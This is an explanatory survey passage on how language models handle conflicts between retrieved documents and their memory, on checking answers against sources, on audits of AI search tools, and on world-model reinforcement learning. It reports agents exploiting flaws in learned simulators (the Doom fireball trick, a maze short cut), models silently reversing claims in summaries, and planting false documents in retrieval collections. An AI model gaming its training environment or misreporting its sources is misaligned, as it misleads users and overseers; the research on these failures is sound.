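ClashEval tested a correction in which the model answers once with the document and once without. The software then keeps the answer in which the model is more confident, relative to its usual confidence with or without a document. For GPT-4o, this raised overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model adopted a false value over its own right answer in 10.7% of all cases, down from 30.4%, but it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document in 8.5%, up from 2.1%.

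The test gave equal weight to conflicts in which only the memory was right and conflicts in which only the document was right. By these figures, the correction reduces errors only if the memory is right in more than about a quarter of such conflicts. With a carefully maintained collection of documents, the memory may be right much less often, and the correction would then increase errors.

#### Training models to follow the passage

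*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 training examples for the first approach, with substituted names, dates and numbers. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette, and the model has to answer "Kiyomori". Such training suits a system that answers questions about a contract or a company policy, where the document determines the right answer. It is risky for general questions, because the examples reward repeating a falsehood. Some substitutions are also absurd, such as a birthplace in "Amritsar, Illinois", so a model might learn to ignore signs that a document is unreliable.

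#### Training models to choose between sources

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, train a model on some examples where the passage is correct and the model's memory is wrong, and on others where the reverse is true. For each training question, the model drafts answers while a stronger model criticises them and a third decides when to stop. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the misleading ones less likely. The method, TRACE, does not need this debate when it answers a user.

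The table averages their results over three kinds of question, with Qwen2.5 7B as the model:

| Method | Right with correct passages, % | Right with false passages, % |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary retrieval prompt | 68.8 | 10.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with retrieved passages | 78.3 | 24.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, which strengthens the use of memory | 77.2 | 36.9 |
| TRACE | 89.6 | 41.4 |

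TRACE improved both columns, so the dilemma does not force a one-for-one trade between the two errors. However, the model was still wrong on more than half of the questions with false passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE was no better than Knowledgeable-R1 on false passages (46.2% against 47.0%). Choosing the better source can't explain all of the gains, because TRACE did better with a false passage than the untrained model did with no passage. Part of the improvement came from training the model to give complete answers, such as "First Lady of the United States" instead of "First", because the scoring required an exact match.

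#### Letting the user's instruction decide

*When Context Misleads* leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts its word choices as it writes. Its method, Intent-Guided Decoding, calculates the probability of each possible next token v from the user's full prompt, from a prompt to follow the passage, and from closed-book prompts. It then combines them:

p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × [p_passage(v) ÷ p_memory(v)]^λ.

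A positive λ shifts the answer towards the passage, and a negative λ shifts it towards memory. Suppose the model gives "Taiwan" a probability of 70% and "Germany" 30% with the full prompt, 90% and 10% with the passage alone, and 5% and 95% from memory. Setting λ to −0.5 raises "Germany" from 30% to 85%, while setting it to 0.5 raises "Taiwan" from 70% to 97%. The software sets λ based on the user's instruction, how strongly the passage and memory disagree, and how confident and reliable each appears.

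Qwen2.5 14B answered 92.8% of the CounterFact questions correctly from memory, but only 36.0% when it saw a misleading passage, even though its prompt told it to put the truth first. The adjustment raised this to 89.4%. Across the tests with misleading passages, the share of answers that repeated the false claim fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. When the passages were correct, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 7.2 percentage points, depending on the model and question set. When the user asked for strict adherence to the passage, the same method made models follow it more closely.

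This approach suits a developer who knows what users want, but it can't determine whether a particular document is true. It also requires access to the model's token probabilities and several calculations for each token. The tests covered models with at most 32 billion parameters.

A simpler use of the same information is to warn the user. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that scores separately whether two texts share a topic and whether they agree on the facts. Its F1 score was 84.3, compared with 71.2 for prompting a language model. F1 is out of 100 and falls with both missed conflicts and false alarms. The test used synthetic statements, so a developer would need to test the detector again on real documents.

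#### Deliberately planted documents

People may also plant false documents in a collection to change a system's answers. This poses the same problem for the model as an accidental error, but planted text may be more persuasive, and several copies may support each other. The main protections are therefore outside the model: limiting who can add or edit documents, recording where each came from, and requiring independent sources to agree on important claims, with pages that copy the same press release counted as one source.

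Extra passages can help a model resist false information, but they can also make it less accurate when the document is correct. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o adopted a false value over its own right answer 58.2% of the time, which fell to 38.3% with four more passages. For Claude Opus, the extra passages also lowered accuracy with a correct document from 93.9% to 84.3%.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

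When the source is right, software can check the answer against it. The software usually splits the answer into separate claims, matches each claim to a passage, and tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. It then keeps, corrects or deletes the claim.

Suppose a news report reads: "Millbrook Bridge closed on 3 May for repairs, which the council expects to take six weeks. It has budgeted £2 million." A system answers: "Millbrook Bridge closed on 3 May after engineers found cracks. The £3 million repairs will take six weeks."

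| Claim | Result of the comparison | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed on 3 May. | Entailed | Keep |
| Engineers had found cracks. | Absent from the report | Delete, or search for another source |
| The repairs cost £3 million. | Contradicted: the budget is £2 million | Correct |
| The repairs will take six weeks. | Overstated: this is the council's expectation | Restore the qualification |

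The corrected answer is: "Millbrook Bridge closed on 3 May for repairs. The council expects them to take six weeks and has budgeted £2 million." The software should check this version too, since a correction can introduce a new error.

The splitting step has to replace pronouns with names, because nobody can check "it closed in May" on its own. Some claims are supported only by two passages together, and a checker that reads one passage at a time will reject them. The procedure can't detect a false source. It also misses omissions, so an answer that reported only the budget and left out the closure would pass.

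Checkers make many mistakes. The grader that OpenAI used disagreed with people on roughly one claim in four, and the one that Fan and colleagues used disagreed with them on roughly one in eight. *FaithBench* tested detectors on summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them, and found that even the best were right only about half the time.

Even a fairly good checker can delete more supported claims than unsupported ones if most claims are supported. If 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the supported claims will flag 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones. Deleting all 135 would lower the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%, but more than two thirds of the deletions would be mistakes. It is therefore better to send flagged claims to a stronger checker or a person, and to delete automatically only where an unsupported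 claim could do serious harm.

### Summaries of documents that contradict the model's knowledge

A summary should report what its source claims, even if the claim is false. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a layout and style, and both present their main claim as the result of a large study. One claim agrees with what models normally accept as true, and the other contradicts it. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer.

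Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were about 96% and 69.6%. All the models tested were less faithful to contradicting documents, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. On political, moral and other disputed questions, where a model has no settled answer, every model was faithful in at least 86.6% of cases.

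These failures differ in how much they mislead a reader. When asked to summarise contradicting documents about safety and social topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to write 46.6% of the summaries and reversed the document's claim without saying so in 1.3%. A version of Tulu 3 70B trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reversed the claim in 46.9%, up from 6.2% before that training. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this training penalises faithful summaries of harmful claims, and that models generalise from those penalties.

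Asking the larger models to reason first made them less faithful to contradicting documents. The share of faithful answers fell from 69.6% to 54.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 66.7% to 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

Ordinary documents probably cause far less trouble, since the test used claims chosen to provoke a conflict. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models wrote text in four languages from short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. False facts lowered the faithfulness score by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a poorly chosen automatic judge would have exaggerated the effect. This small effect is compatible with the large gaps in the earlier test if safety training causes most of those gaps, because a false fact about a Czech town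 is unlikely to trigger safety behavior.

When models answer questions about a supplied text, a more common problem is that their answers go beyond it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models and found that most faithfulness errors came from answering when the text didn't contain enough information, so models need to get better at declining to answer.

### Audits of AI search and news answers

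Two audits from 2025 tested finished products, where search errors, false sources and misreporting all affect the result. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar (2025) of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles. They asked each tool to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the article in the first three results.

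The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses and never declined to answer. The test measures whether a tool can trace a quotation to its source, not how often it misreports what an article contains.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) examined that question more directly in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had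 significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The joint study partly repeats an earlier one by the BBC alone, in which 51% of answers had significant problems. Among the BBC's answers in the joint study, the share was 37%. That suggests some improvement within months, although neither figure describes the assistants of late 2026. The 45% figure includes problems with attribution, missing context and the separation of fact from opinion, so it is not a rate of false answers. As with the legal research tools that cited real cases for claims those cases didn't support, a link to a genuine source did not guarantee that the source supported the answer.

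### Telling the failures apart

To diagnose a wrong answer, a developer needs the passage the system used, the answer the model gives without any external sources, and an independent source for the correct answer. A single wrong answer can involve more than one failure.

| Failure | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | The answer matches the passage, but an independent or newer source contradicts both. Nothing in the answer itself may look wrong. | Correct or remove the document, record its origin and date, and require a second independent source for important claims. |
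| The source contradicts parametric memory | The closed-book answer differs from the passage, and the system's answer may change with small changes in wording. | Decide which source has priority for each type of question. Where neither clearly does, show both values with their sources. |
| The answer misstates a correct source | The passage does not entail the claim, or the answer drops a qualification that the passage contains. | Check the answer claim by claim, then correct or delete what the passage does not support. For summaries, also check for omissions. |

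## Training an agent with a learned model of its environment

Retrieved documents can supply facts, but an agent that chooses actions needs to predict where each action would lead. It can learn a world model for this purpose from its own experience. The basic procedure comes from Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1991:

1. The agent acts in the real environment.
2. It records each state, action, reward and next state.
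3. It fits a world model to the records.
4. It practises in the model. For a given state and action, the model predicts the reward and the next state, and the agent updates its value estimates as if the step had been real.
5. It acts in the real environment again, with better estimates and new records to collect.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example has learned the inflated values from the first table, 10 for moving right from B and 9 for moving left. It then moves right from B, hits the wall and earns nothing. Applying the update rule once lowers the estimate for moving right only from 10 to 9, because the rule still uses the inflated value of being in B. But the model now includes the wall, and about 40 rounds of updates in the model bring the estimates for all three recorded moves to within 0.1 of their true values, without the agent taking another step in the real environment.

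The agent could get the same result by replaying its records, and Palenicek and colleagues found that replay did about as well as a learned model on their control tasks. A model adds to replay when it predicts steps that are not in the records, but those predictions are also the most likely to be wrong. In this example, the real collision corrected the mistake, and the practice only spread the correction. Most agents in the experiments below could also try actions for themselves, so their high scores don't show that their models predicted untried actions correctly.

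### Planning at decision time or practising beforehand

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between using a model to act and using it to learn. An agent that plans at decision time uses the model to choose each action. It makes a rollout from the current state for each of several candidate plans, feeding the model's predictions back into the model to get a sequence of future states. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest predicted reward.

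The alternative is to train a policy on rollouts in advance, which researchers call training in imagination. The finished agent acts quickly because it follows its policy instead of planning, which takes computing time at every step. Planning is more flexible, though, because a model of how a robot moves stays valid when the designer changes the task.

The two uses can be combined. Designs also differ in which steps they train on. Dyna uses both real and predicted steps, while the Dreamer agents described below train their policy only on predicted ones.

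### PETS: planning with five networks

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an agent called PETS that plans at every step and has no trained policy. Its world model is a set of neural networks that take a state and an action as input. For each number that describes the next state, such as a joint angle, a network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². If the recorded value is s′, training minimises

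(s′ − μ)² ÷ σ² + log σ²,

added up over all the numbers and records. A larger variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the second term, so a network does best when its variance matches the real scatter in the data. The variance therefore represents randomness in the environment. It is no guide to how little data the network had, and Chua and colleagues warn that it takes arbitrary values for inputs unlike the training data.

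PETS represents that second kind of uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same task. Each of its five networks learns from a different random resample of the records. The networks tend to disagree more where the records are sparse.

To choose an action, the software samples many candidate action sequences and simulates each one from 20 copies of the current state. One of the five networks predicts what happens to each copy, and that network either stays the same throughout or is chosen again at random at every step. A sequence's score is its total reward, averaged over the copies. The software then samples new sequences similar to the best ones so far. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. After each trial, it retrains the networks on all the data it has recorded.

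Averaging the predictions of several networks gives some protection against overrated actions. Suppose four networks predict a reward of 10 for an unfamiliar plan, and a fifth predicts a fall and therefore a reward of −20. The average is 4, so the agent chooses a familiar plan worth 7, although with only one of the networks it would probably have chosen the unfamiliar plan. Averaging doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake.

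PETS became known for how little data it needed. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it used 1/8 as many steps as SAC and 1/125 as many as PPO, two standard methods that learn without a world model. On all four tasks in the study, it reached PPO's final level in fewer than 100 trials. The learning curves plot the highest reward so far in each run, so they would not show any later loss of performance.

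Chua and colleagues also compared versions of the model. Ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. A single network that doesn't predict a variance did worst. This suggests that representing uncertainty helps, which may be partly because it reduces errors on unfamiliar actions. But this comparison and the one with SAC and PPO measured reward, not prediction errors.

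The early results did not carry over to every task. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested PETS and a new method on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Within 400,000 steps, the new method earned almost four times as much reward as PETS. It reached 92% of SAC's best result with 13% of the data, so in this case the model again brought faster learning but a slightly lower final score.

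### Dreamer: practising in a compressed world

PETS works with a short list of numbers such as joint angles. An agent with a camera receives thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant to the task, and predicting them all is slow. The Dreamer agents instead learn a compact state from the images and predict how that state will change.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. An encoder compresses each image into a code, and a second network keeps a running summary of past codes and actions. A predictor estimates the next code from the summary alone, before the encoder processes the next image. Other networks use the summary and the code to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the image.

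Training minimises the errors in these reconstructions and predictions, plus the mismatch between the guessed code and the real one. It reduces the mismatch mainly by improving the guess. It also makes the codes easier to predict, but gives this a tenth of the weight. The codes could become perfectly predictable by containing no information about the image. To discourage this, training ignores the mismatch once it is small.

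The agent then practises in the model. Starting from a recorded moment, one network (the actor) chooses actions, the model predicts 16 steps, and another network (the critic) estimates the value of each predicted state. While the episode continues, the return at step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ + λ × Rₜ₊₁],

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the later predictions get. At the last step, R is simply the critic's estimate. Training makes actions more likely if they lead to higher returns than the critic expected.

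The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of its size. If rewards arrived steadily, about 95% of a state's value would come from rewards after the end of the rollout, where only the critic can estimate it. An agent with this kind of world model still needs learned value estimates, which can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It outperformed PPO in every group of tasks. On 57 Atari games, with the standard budget of 200 million frames, it also outperformed MuZero, another model-based agent. However, it only matched the best specialised methods on 20 simulated robot tasks that used joint readings instead of images, and it scored lower than EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, when training was limited to two hours of Atari play.

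In Minecraft, all ten DreamerV3 agents learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time, without human examples. None of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. The task was somewhat easier than the normal game because blocks broke faster and agents could craft each item with a single command.

These experiments measure scores and how much data the agents needed. ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, comes closest to testing unfamiliar cases. DreamerV3 beat two specialised methods on it when all three were given 50 million frames. But the agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels from the same generator, so the test levels differed from the training levels only in their details.

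### Dreamer 4 and imitation of the same recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained their Dreamer 4 agent offline, using only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. The agent received the screen image and controlled the mouse and keyboard. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find a diamond.

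Dreamer 4 first trains a large world model on the recordings. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, using the world model's internal representation of the game. Finally, it improves its policy by practising inside the model. The comparison agents learned by imitation alone, and one of them started from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

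| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Imitation starting from the world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, which adds practice in the model | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

For the iron pickaxe, more than half of the gain over plain imitation came before the agent practiced in the model. Learning to predict the game produced a representation that made imitation more effective, perhaps partly because the world model trained on all the recordings, while plain imitation trained only on the relevant parts. Practice then raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0%. The diamond result is 7 successful episodes compared with none. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but the true rate is uncertain (95% Wilson interval 0.3% to 1.4%), even before allowing for differences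 between training runs.

OpenAI's VPT, an older agent, never made an iron pickaxe in this test, although it had learned from 270,000 hours of other Minecraft videos. Its data and design were different, so its result is weaker evidence about the effect of a world model than the results in the table.

The experiment measures success in the game, so it gives only indirect evidence about extrapolation. If the model had greatly overrated the actions that the policy learned to prefer, practice should have made the agent worse in the real game, but the agent improved. The design also limits how far the policy can stray, because every rollout starts from a recorded moment and training penalises the policy for moving away from the one learned by imitation. Fujimoto and colleagues also kept their agent close to its data. Part of Dreamer 4's reliability may therefore come from this restriction rather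 than from accurate predictions about unfamiliar actions.

Two further tests in the study measure the model's predictions directly. In the first, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, by playing inside a world model. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of an earlier model, Oasis. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to generate large structures that nobody had built, an extrapolation error in which the model continued a familiar pattern regardless of the player's actions. Dreamer 4's model had problems too. It could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes changed.

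In the second test, the model trained on videos from all three of the game's regions but received the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld, the ordinary landscape. It then had to predict the effects of actions in the other two, the Nether and the End. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a model gained from having the actions for every region. So what the model learned about actions in the Overworld carried over to regions that looked very different. But it did need videos of those regions, since an earlier version trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions for the Nether.

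### A 2026 successor and real robots

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a smaller model with a similar design on 200 simulated tasks and compared its predictions with the simulators' output. Its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. The model could adapt to an entirely new environment with as few as 50 real trajectories (records of single attempts at a task). Unlike most work on these agents, this study measures extrapolation errors in the world model itself. The results suggest that a world model still needs some data from a new environment, though perhaps only a little.

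The published results on physical robots mainly concern how fast they learn. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes DayDreamer, which keeps the structure of Dreamer's world model but collects its data on real robots instead of in a simulator. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *World Models* that a four-legged robot trained this way learned to walk in one hour. That is fast enough to make learning on real hardware practical, but the robot could correct wrong predictions when it stumbled. In Dreamer 4's robot experiment, people steered a robot arm in generated video, and no agent controlled a real one.

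### MuZero: predicting only what planning needs

A Dreamer model learns to reconstruct the whole image, including details that don't affect the score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed that requirement in their agent MuZero. It has three learned functions:

- **Representation** turns the recent observations, such as the positions on a Go board, into a hidden state.
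- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and predicts its value and the probability that the agent will choose each action, known as the policy prior.

The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the real one. Training runs the model from a recorded position through the next five recorded actions, and adjusts all three functions to reduce the errors in its predicted rewards, values and action probabilities. The value target is the final result in board games, and in other environments it combines real rewards with a later estimate from the search. The target for the action probabilities is how often the search tried each action.

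The search builds a tree of possible futures. At each branch, it follows the action a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a)),

where Q is the action's average predicted value so far, P is its policy prior, n counts how often the search has tried it and N counts all tries at that branch. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly. The second term directs the search towards actions that are promising but little explored. MuZero ran 800 such simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

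MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi without being given their rules to plan with, and it matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that planned with a perfect simulator. On Atari, a version of MuZero that re-analysed its old games reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's after 200 million frames. The best agent without a world model scored 431% on the same amount of data. These agents differed in many ways, so Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training with ordinary value learning and removed the search. On Ms. Pacman, the one game they tested, that version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

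Again, these results concern learning speed and scores. Another experiment tested the model on longer searches than it was trained with. In Go, MuZero performed as well as a perfect simulator, even with 10 seconds per move instead of about 0.1. In Atari, the benefit of longer searches levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two later versions of MuZero. MuZero Unplugged applies the same search to fixed recordings. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict the hidden state that the representation function produces at the next step, so the model learns from more than rewards, values and action choices.

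### Why planning can help despite a poor model

Jinke He and colleagues directly measured how well MuZero's model evaluates actions the agent would not normally take. They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games: Cart Pole (balancing a pole), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers started from states the agents had reached, tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions in both the learned model and the real game, and compared the total rewards.

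In all three games and throughout training, the model's error was larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Even for the agent's own policy, the predictions were accurate only a few steps ahead. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate in evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a serious limitation because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

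To isolate the model's contribution, they then had the agents search with equal prior probabilities for all actions and estimated values from rollouts instead of the value network. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, it worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search with the real game as its model.

The search did better with the learned policy prior because the prior steers it towards actions that the model predicts accurately. Suppose the search has visited a familiar action once and found a value of 0.5. The model would wrongly predict 0.8 for an unfamiliar action, whose value counts as 0 until the search tries it. If the prior is 0.99 for the familiar action and 0.01 for the unfamiliar one, the formula doesn't select the unfamiliar action within 50 simulations. With equal priors, the formula selects the unfamiliar action on the third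 simulation, and the search finds the false 0.8 and comes to prefer that action. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that searches with the learned prior ran into smaller prediction errors.

Planning near the current policy can still improve on it. With enough simulations, planning beat the policy prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Small improvements can also add up if the agent keeps playing. The agent tries a slightly better action suggested by the search, and the resulting data makes the model more accurate around that action before the next search. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that planning helped mainly by producing better data and training targets, and that in most tasks it added little after training.

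An agent limited to recorded data can't collect these new records, so it depends more on staying close to the actions in that data. However, the three games are simple and have no randomness, and the results apply to a model trained only on rewards, values and action choices. He and colleagues suggest that models trained to reconstruct images, like Dreamer's, may generalise better when data is scarce, but they did not test this.

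## Limiting how far an agent plans with an imperfect model

A world model that predicts the next step well can still predict the next hundred poorly. In a rollout, the model's first prediction becomes the input for its second, so any error carries over. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward also tends to choose plans whose reward the model overestimates. Both problems usually get worse as rollouts get longer, so many methods keep rollouts short.

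### How one-step errors compound

Suppose that a single prediction is never off by more than ε, and that the model never magnifies a difference between two input states by more than a factor of L. After k steps, the predicted state is off by some amount eₖ. At the next step, the model starts from this wrong state, which contributes an error of up to L × eₖ, and it adds up to ε of its own:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × eₖ + ε.

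Starting from a correct state, this gives

eₖ ≤ ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the short proof and concludes that a low one-step error controls planning errors only indirectly. For ε = 0.01, the largest possible errors are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.64 |

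When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total levels off. When L is above 1, they can grow without limit, as when a balanced pole starts to tip. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared systems, data and training methods, and found that the system's own dynamics had the strongest effect on the size and shape of the error. Tasks with a lot of physical contact are especially hard, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026). In these tasks, a tiny error in position can cause a large error in the outcome, as when a gripper that is a millimetre out of place misses an object.

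The bound assumes that ε holds at every state in the rollout. But predicted states can drift away from the training data, and one-step errors may be much larger there. A developer who tests the model only on recorded states will miss these errors. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trains the model on its own predicted states so that it learns to handle them. In a simple shooting game, this made planning possible with a flawed model, while standard training failed entirely.

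Error can grow faster in predicted returns than in predicted states, because a return adds up the rewards along the way. If the state error grows by ε at each step, and each predicted reward is off by as much as the state, the total error can reach 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times ε over 10 steps and 5,050 times ε over 100. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives this kind of quadratic growth and shows that the reward model's own errors add up only linearly.

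Another approach is to predict several steps at once. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, trained a network that takes the current state and a sequence of actions and outputs all the following states in one pass, so it never has to use its own predictions as input. They tested it on 19 simulated humanoid tasks and on a real four-legged robot that walked on two legs. But *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) describes this as only a partial solution to compounding errors. Distant states are still hard to predict, and as action sequences get longer, the records cover a smaller share of the possible ones.

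### Why optimisation favours flattering errors

Errors in both directions might cancel out if the agent evaluated a single fixed plan, but an agent compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Suppose that 1,000 plans are each worth 10, and that the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 13.2. With only 10 plans, it would be about 11.5. The more plans the agent compares, the more the model overestimates the one it chooses.

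The agent loses nothing in this example because the plans are equally good, but it would lose if the model scored a plan worth 8 at 13. The same kind of selection inflated the value estimates in the two-state example, but here the errors come from the world model. This is called model exploitation. It can happen even if nothing in the agent represents that the model is wrong, because the optimiser keeps whatever scores well. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze agent that takes a short cut through a wall because its model allows it.

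### An agent trained inside a copy of a game

The best-known case comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used Take Cover, a scenario based on the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). An average above 750 over 100 consecutive games counts as solving the task.

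Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next image's 64 numbers and whether the player would die, so it could simulate the game. The agent's policy was a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers that took the compressed image and the world model's internal memory as inputs. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the formula to make the agent survive longer in the simulation, and the agent played the real game only afterwards.

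In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the monsters in the copy from shooting any fireballs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. These tricks have no equivalent in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent could search efficiently for ways to manipulate the copy because it had access to the world model's internal memory, which a player of the real game never sees. They say such policies usually fail in the real game because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The errors the agent exploited were therefore extrapolation errors.

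To make this harder, they used a model that predicts a range of possible futures. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software samples from that range. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives average scores and standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the copy | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
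| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, and the best earlier agent scored 820 ± 58.

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents survived almost to the time limit in the copy but did no better than random play in the real game. In a longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The model represents the future as a mixture of alternatives, such as a monster firing or holding still, and with so little randomness it never switched to an alternative in which a fireball formed. With no fireballs to dodge, the agent learned nothing useful. In the early experiments, by contrast, the agent's movements had stopped the fireballs.

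Added randomness helped because the model sometimes sampled less likely futures, which brought the fireballs back. It also made tricks unreliable, since a sequence of moves that depends on exact predictions fails when the predictions vary. The noisier copy was harder than the real game, so the agent trained at 1.15 scored higher in the real game than in the copy. At 1.30, the agent's average score in the real game fell, perhaps because the copy had become too hard to learn from, but its scores varied less.

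A developer can't find the right temperature from scores in the copy. Those scores fell with every increase in temperature, and the agent that scored highest in the copy had the lowest real score. The exact best temperature is also uncertain, because the scores are averaged over repeated games, not repeated training runs.

Larger models haven't removed the problem. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to lift a box entirely inside a world model with 1.4 billion parameters. Over seven rounds of data collection, they searched for policies that earned false rewards in the model, ran those policies on the robot, and retrained the model on the results.

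### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation without reference to a particular algorithm. Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

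In other words, the model reverses the ranking of the two policies. The definition depends only on the order of the returns, so a model that overrated every policy by the same amount would not be exploitable. This fits one common use of world models, comparing policies before trying them. *PlayWorld* (2026) notes that for robots that handle objects, even small errors in a video model can make policy rankings inconsistent.

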